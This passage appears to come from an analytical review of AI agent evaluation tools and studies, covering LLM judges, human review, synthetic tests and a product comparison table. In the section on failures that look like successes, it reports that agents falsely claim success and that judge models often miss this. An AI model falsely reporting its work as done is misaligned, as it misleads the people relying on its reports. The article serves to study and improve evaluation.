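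Language models also have trouble designing evaluations. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, asked coding assistants to write evaluations for 20 agents. The assistants sometimes planned sensible criteria and then wrote code that only counted keywords. At the first attempt, 17.5 per cent of the evaluations ran and gave meaningful results. That share rose to 65 per cent when the assistants also received written procedures, templates and current documentation.

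### Is there "strong alignment" with human labels?

*Agentic CLEAR* claims "strong alignment with human-annotated errors" in its abstract. The annotations come from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), for which experts marked 841 errors in 148 traces and sorted them into about 20 categories. Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer used 117 of these traces and the 12 categories that concern reasoning and planning. They had Claude Opus 4.6 match the issues their tool had found to the categories, checked the matches, and then measured how often the tool and the experts assigned the same categories to the same trace.

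The measure is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common categories dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random, in proportion to frequency | 0.342 | 0.288 |
| Always name the four commonest categories | 0.459 | 0.199 |
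| OSS-120B, full and partial matches | 0.427 | 0.374 |
| GPT-5, full matches only | 0.467 | 0.368 |
| GPT-5, full and partial matches | 0.497 | 0.459 |

"Strong" overstates the results. The best version of the tool has a micro-F1 of 0.497, only slightly above the 0.459 for a method that doesn't use the trace, and OSS-120B scores below that method. The tool's macro-F1 of 0.459 is better evidence, since it is more than double the 0.199 from always naming the most common categories, which shows that the tool detects some of the rarer kinds of error. But the best figures depend on partial matches, which let one issue count towards as many as four categories. The paper's conclusion uses only the word "alignment", which fits the results better.

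### Finding the mistake

Deshpande and colleagues at Patronus AI gave eight models a harder task than Agentic CLEAR faced in the comparison with TRAIL's labels, because the models also had to find the step where each error occurred. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the type and the place right for 18 per cent of errors in research runs and 5 per cent in coding runs. Length was part of the difficulty. The coding traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the models could not take in the full text.

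Newer models haven't solved this by themselves. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 whole traces from TRAIL. It scored 14.6 per cent on the research runs and 1.4 per cent on the coding runs. When their software had the same model assess each step separately and added some checks on the whole run, the scores rose to 61.6 and 63.8 per cent.

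Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which makes the software. Their measure is the share of a judge's reported errors that were correct, which favours cautious judges because missed errors don't count. On F1 for the error types, which does penalise misses, the gap was much smaller, at 0.547 against 0.434 for research and 0.698 against 0.504 for coding. Still, the improvement in finding the right step is large. It doesn't contradict the advantage of whole-run scores in Agentic CLEAR, because predicting whether a run succeeded is a different task from finding what went wrong in it.

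Putting a judge inside an agent doesn't necessarily help either. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the first error in 15.7 per cent of cases, both on its own and inside the coding agent Codex.

### Failures that look like successes

An agent that admits it failed is easy to grade, but false claims of success are harder to detect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well five judge models could distinguish them from real successes, and no combination of model and prompt had an AUC above 0.65. Giving Claude Sonnet the full task specification, which was more than the agent had received, changed its AUC from 0.640 to 0.632. The judges tended to treat a long series of tool calls as a sign that the work was done, whether or not the calls had changed anything. A separate detector reached an AUC of 0.953 on some of the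 same data, so the traces contained useful evidence.

This probably explains part of the contrast with GPT-5's 0.890 on AppWorld. Agentic CLEAR's test included all the runs, and a judge can get a high AUC there by recognising the obvious failures. If a developer has already filtered out crashes and apologies, the judge will probably do worse on the remaining runs.

Coding agents are also difficult for language models to grade. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) collected code changes by 35 agents for 250 SWE-bench problems and asked three language models to judge whether each change fixed the problem. The judges read the problem and the change, but couldn't run the code or see the agent's trace. For a typical agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40 per cent of the changes that had failed the benchmark's tests, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66 per cent. Those tests sometimes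 reject good code, so some of these verdicts may have been right.

On the same problems, the judges also accepted failed changes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Stronger agents may make more plausible mistakes. Developers usually intend a new version of an agent to be stronger than the last, so some of the improvement in its score could come from failures that are harder to spot.

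Li checked this with 20 pairs of successive versions. The judges ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, so they can separate agents that differ a lot, but they were less reliable on close comparisons. In 11 of 60 comparisons, the judge's scores led to a different conclusion from the tests, and in eight of those they indicated an improvement that the tests didn't confirm. One new configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 0.4 percentage points fewer problems than the old one, but GPT-6 Sol scored it 9.6 points higher. No judge's scores clearly favored a version that was clearly worse on the tests.

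A judge that disagrees with a benchmark may still be right. In Li's smaller test on customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's outcome check didn't count. If the agent handles refunds, the shop might want the judge's stricter reading. The developer has to decide which rules matter before using the score to choose the better version.

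## What do people add, and does the survey's comparison of tools hold up?

People at the shop have to decide which rules the refund agent must follow and check whether an automated judge applies them properly. Yehudai and colleagues report that most evaluation frameworks support this kind of human-in-the-loop evaluation. People can annotate (label or correct) runs, and developers can build test sets from production logs. In the preprint, Yehudai and colleagues also say that feedback on live runs helps developers adjust the agent's configuration.

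### From a failed run to a test case

Suppose the refund agent pays $120 for the $30 kettle. The error could become a test case as follows:

1. Someone notices the run. LangChain, in *How to manage datasets in the UI*, suggests looking at runs with poor user feedback, but a customer who received $90 too much probably won't complain. The shop is more likely to find this error by comparing refunds with prices, or by reading a random sample of runs.
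2. The run goes into an annotation queue, a list of runs waiting for human review. A reviewer marks the refund as wrong and notes that the agent paid the order total instead of the price of the item.
3. The reviewer changes the expected refund to $30 and adds the run to the test set. In LangSmith, corrections from the queue carry over to the test set automatically.
4. The developer changes the agent's instructions and runs the new version on all the saved cases, which now number 41 instead of 40.
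5. If the new version refunds $30 and does no worse on the other cases, the developer releases it. The kettle stays in the test set in case a later version makes the same mistake.

To repeat the run, the agent needs the customer's message, the original order record and a payment tool that moves no real money. A single success could be luck. If the new version still overpays one time in five, it has an 80 per cent chance of passing one trial but only a 33 per cent chance of passing five in a row. Yehudai and colleagues describe a measure based on this idea, pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs.

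A test set made from failures is good for catching old mistakes, but it contains a far higher share of hard cases than the agent's normal work, so its pass rate is a poor estimate of how often customers get the right refund.

### How much do teams rely on people?

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers between April and November 2025. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation methods for agents in production or pilot use, 74 per cent used human review, 52 per cent used LLM judges and 42 per cent used fixed rules. With so few answers, the 74 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 15 points.

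The abstract goes further, saying that 74 per cent depend "primarily" on human evaluation. Respondents could choose several methods, so their answers show which ones they used but not which they mainly relied on. The category is also broad enough to include engineers who approve an agent's proposed action before it is carried out, which is closer to supervising the agent than to evaluating it.

A larger survey, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, had similar results. It received 1,340 responses in late 2025. Among organisations that evaluated their agents, 59.8 per cent used human review and 53.3 per cent used LLM judges. LangChain sells one of the tools in question, and 63 per cent of the respondents worked in technology, so neither survey is representative. Still, both suggest that LLM judges had not replaced human reviewers by the end of 2025.

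Teams built test sets less often than the features of the tools might suggest. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no set of tasks with expected outputs, and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and live comparisons instead. Four of the other five had built theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets. In regulated fields, collecting and labelling the data could take months.

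### Correcting the judge

All the interviewed teams that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. The judge rated its confidence in each response, and experts checked the low-confidence cases plus a random sample of the rest.

This saves a lot of time. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a week and a reviewer needs three minutes per trace. Reading all of them would take 50 hours. If the judge is unsure about 50 runs and the shop samples 2 per cent of the other 950, the reviewer reads 69 runs in about three and a half hours. The random sample is meant to catch verdicts that are confident but wrong, and 19 runs a week may be too few. If 5 per cent of the confident verdicts were wrong, there would still be a 38 per cent chance that the sample included none of them.

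Reviewers' labels can also improve the judge. Langfuse recommends sending disagreements and low-confidence cases to people and using their labels to recalibrate the judge. Galileo's Autotune feature automates part of this. A reviewer corrects a score and explains the correction in ordinary language, and the software rewrites the judge's prompt and shows what changed. Developers can test the new prompt before using it. Another feature measures how well a judge agrees with a labelled dataset. Developers should keep the labels for that test separate from the ones that shaped the prompt, or the judge will look better than it is.

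All of this depends on the human labels being right. Yehudai and colleagues don't discuss what happens when reviewers disagree. They call human annotation resource-intensive in their discussion of benchmarks, but not in their review of the tools.

Galileo charts the percentage agreement between annotators, but this number can be misleading when most runs are good. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 refunds, each passes 90, and they agree on 88. They agree on only four of the 16 refunds that at least one of them failed, and they would agree on about 82 of the 100 if each had picked 10 failures at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

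Some disagreement is normal even in easier tasks. When Pan and colleagues had three people sort survey answers by business sector, the average kappa was 0.64. For refunds, a low kappa might mean the returns policy is vague about, say, whether a hairline crack counts as damage. Rewriting the policy could then help more than hiring another reviewer.

### Synthetic test cases

A new agent has no logs to learn from, and even a heavily used one may rarely encounter the cases that matter most. Developers can use synthetic data for these cases, meaning test cases written by a language model. Yehudai and colleagues mention that tools from Patronus AI and Databricks generate such test cases from a customer's own examples.

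For the refund agent, the developer might supply five real complaints and ask a model for 50 more, including some from customers who demand too much money. A person then has to check the cases and their expected answers. If the model gives a wrong expected answer, the test will penalise an agent that gets the refund right.

Simulated customers can also be too easy to deal with. 8th Light, in *Production is the New Prototype*, recounts a 2026 conference talk about an agent for customers of the ride-hailing company Lyft. The agent performed poorly after release because the simulated users in its tests had been too polite, patient and detailed, whereas real riders were impatient and answered in one or two words. The team fine-tuned a model on real customers' messages and added characters such as a "Refund Seeker", which made the tests harder and brought their results closer to live performance.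 LangChain likewise warns that synthetic data is "no full substitute for real data".

### Comparing two versions

Most of the tools support A/B comparison, in which a developer looks at the inputs, outputs and scores of two versions side by side. Yehudai and colleagues note that some, such as Patronus AI, also compare combined results across many runs. Both versions usually work through the same saved cases, unlike in website A/B tests, where each live user sees only one version.

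Suppose the old refund agent passes 30 of the 41 saved cases and the new one passes 34. The side-by-side view might show that the new version fixed seven cases and broke three. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 34 per cent of the time, so the developer doesn't yet have much evidence of an improvement. The three broken cases are still worth examining.

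If the developer changed only the instructions and ran enough trials, they could attribute a clear difference in pass rates to the new instructions. But they couldn't tell which step in the run made the difference. According to Yehudai and colleagues, tracing differences in outcome to specific steps or decisions "is not yet possible".

Zhaohui Wang's *AGENTTRACE* (2026) describes an attempt at a related problem, finding the step that caused a failure in a system of several agents. The software turns the log into a graph in which each action is a node. It links two actions if the same agent took them consecutively, if a message between agents connects them, or if one uses data the other produced. It follows these links backwards from the visible error to collect earlier actions, then ranks them by a weighted score in which an action's position in the run counts for 70 per cent.

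AgentTrace ranked the true cause first in 94.9 per cent of 550 failures, compared with 68.5 per cent for GPT-4. But Wang constructed all the failures by generating correct runs of 8 to 15 actions and planting one bug in each, 60 per cent of them at the second or third step. Position alone was enough to find the cause in 87.3 per cent of cases. AgentTrace still found 92.7 per cent of the bugs planted at the seventh step or later, so it wasn't simply guessing an early step. Wang argues that early decisions shape later ones in real systems too, which is plausible, but AgentTrace has not yet been tested on production traces or failures with several causes.

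AgentTrace also doesn't test causes directly. When Wang built the benchmark, he checked that removing each bug prevented the error, but the software never reruns an agent with the suspected step changed. It explains single failures, not differences between two versions.

A direct test would restart the refund agent many times from just before the suspected step, using the old decision in half the runs and the new one in the other half, and compare the results. A developer could do this by hand in a simulated shop that can be reset to an earlier state. So "not yet possible" is probably too strong a claim for a small agent in a simulator, but AgentTrace doesn't refute that claim for ordinary logs.

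### The table of eight products

Yehudai and colleagues summarise the tools in a table, which is identical in the 2025 preprint and the 2026 paper:

| Product | Stepwise scoring | Monitoring | Trajectory assessment | Human in the loop | Synthetic data | A/B comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Langfuse | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Google Vertex AI | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
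| Arize AI | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Galileo | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Patronus AI | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AgentEvals | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Databricks Mosaic AI | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The survey's comparison table doesn't quite match its text. Yehudai and colleagues write that all evaluation platforms monitor agents continuously, but the table has a "no" for AgentEvals. The table is probably right, since AgentEvals is a package of grading functions and LangChain's monitoring product is LangSmith. The table also leaves out W&B Weave, which the 2026 text lists.

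It is unclear how Yehudai and colleagues checked the tools' features. Their appendix describes a careful search for papers, with inclusion criteria and advice from experts, but no procedure for testing products or reading their documentation. They also don't define the columns, so a "yes" could mean that a feature works as soon as the developer switches it on, or only that the developer can build it.

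### Checking the noes

Five of the 15 noes are for AgentEvals, and they fit its narrow purpose. Of the other ten, three are wrong or out of date, one depends on the definition and one holds up.

The survey's "no" for LangSmith under synthetic data was probably wrong from the start. A version of LangChain's guide to managing datasets that appears to predate the March 2025 preprint explains how to generate examples with a language model. The user chooses some existing examples for the model to follow, says how many new ones to create, and edits the results before adding them to the dataset. LangChain's newer documentation still describes this feature.

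Both of the survey's "no" entries for Galileo were out of date by 23 October 2025, more than eight months before the survey was published in July 2026. That day, in *Four New Agent Evaluation Metrics*, Bronsdon (2025) announced a metric called Agent Flow, which checks whether an agent follows the intended workflow, and also mentioned generating synthetic test data. Splunk, which now runs the product, describes Agent Flow in its current documentation as a check on the agent's trajectory and also explains how to extend a dataset with synthetic rows.

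Langfuse is harder to classify. Its guide *Evaluating LLM Agents* has a section on trajectory evaluation. The guide is undated, but its example code uses GPT-5 mini, so it can't be older than August 2025. The developer writes a prompt for an LLM judge, which compares the tools the agent used with an expected list. The guide describes this as checking the sequence, but its prompt has the judge ignore order, like the unordered mode in AgentEvals. The survey's "no" is fair only if the column is limited to ready-made features and excludes what a developer can set up.

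The survey's "no" for synthetic data generation in Langfuse seems right. In an undated guide, Langfuse tells developers to generate test cases with an outside tool, Ragas, and then upload them.

The remaining five "no" entries are unconfirmed. They concern trajectory assessment in Arize, Patronus AI and Databricks, and human review and synthetic data in Vertex AI. The three on trajectories are doubtful because Yehudai and colleagues count an LLM judge that reads the whole sequence of steps as trajectory assessment, so any product that can give a full trace to a custom judge would seem to qualify.

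Two of the names have also changed. TechTarget, in *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability*, reported that Cisco expected to complete its purchase of Galileo between 25 April and 25 July 2026. By June, Splunk, a Cisco company, had announced that the purchase was complete, and it now sells the technology as Splunk Agent Observability. Google's Vertex AI is now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to Galileo's release notes.

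A developer who relied on the table might reject Galileo over a feature that the table wrongly shows as missing. The columns are more useful as a list of questions to ask each vendor.

### Safety and company rules

Galileo now has built-in checks for safety and policy compliance, which Yehudai and colleagues say most frameworks lack. Its release notes list ready-made metrics for toxic inputs and outputs, as well as Agent Control, which can block leaks of personal data and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the agent will read). Lin, in *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, adds that the company's library of evaluators covers "safety compliance" and that its guardrails can intercept a harmful output in under 200 milliseconds. The survey's claim about most frameworks may still be true, since Galileo is only one of them.

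General safety checks also wouldn't help much with the refund agent's main risk, because a polite message about a $120 refund isn't toxic and doesn't leak anything. To catch the error, the software needs the shop's own rules. Agent Flow can take these as tests written in ordinary language, such as "the agent must read the returns policy before paying". Splunk recommends it for agents that must follow strict process rules. But the vendor can't know what the returns policy requires, so someone at the shop still has to write the tests.

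According to 8th Light's conference notes, compliance staff at the financial company Chime now do some of this work by helping to write the evaluations. The legal team used to explain the rules at the start of a project and then approve or block the product just before release. Now developers can find out within hours if a change breaks a rule.
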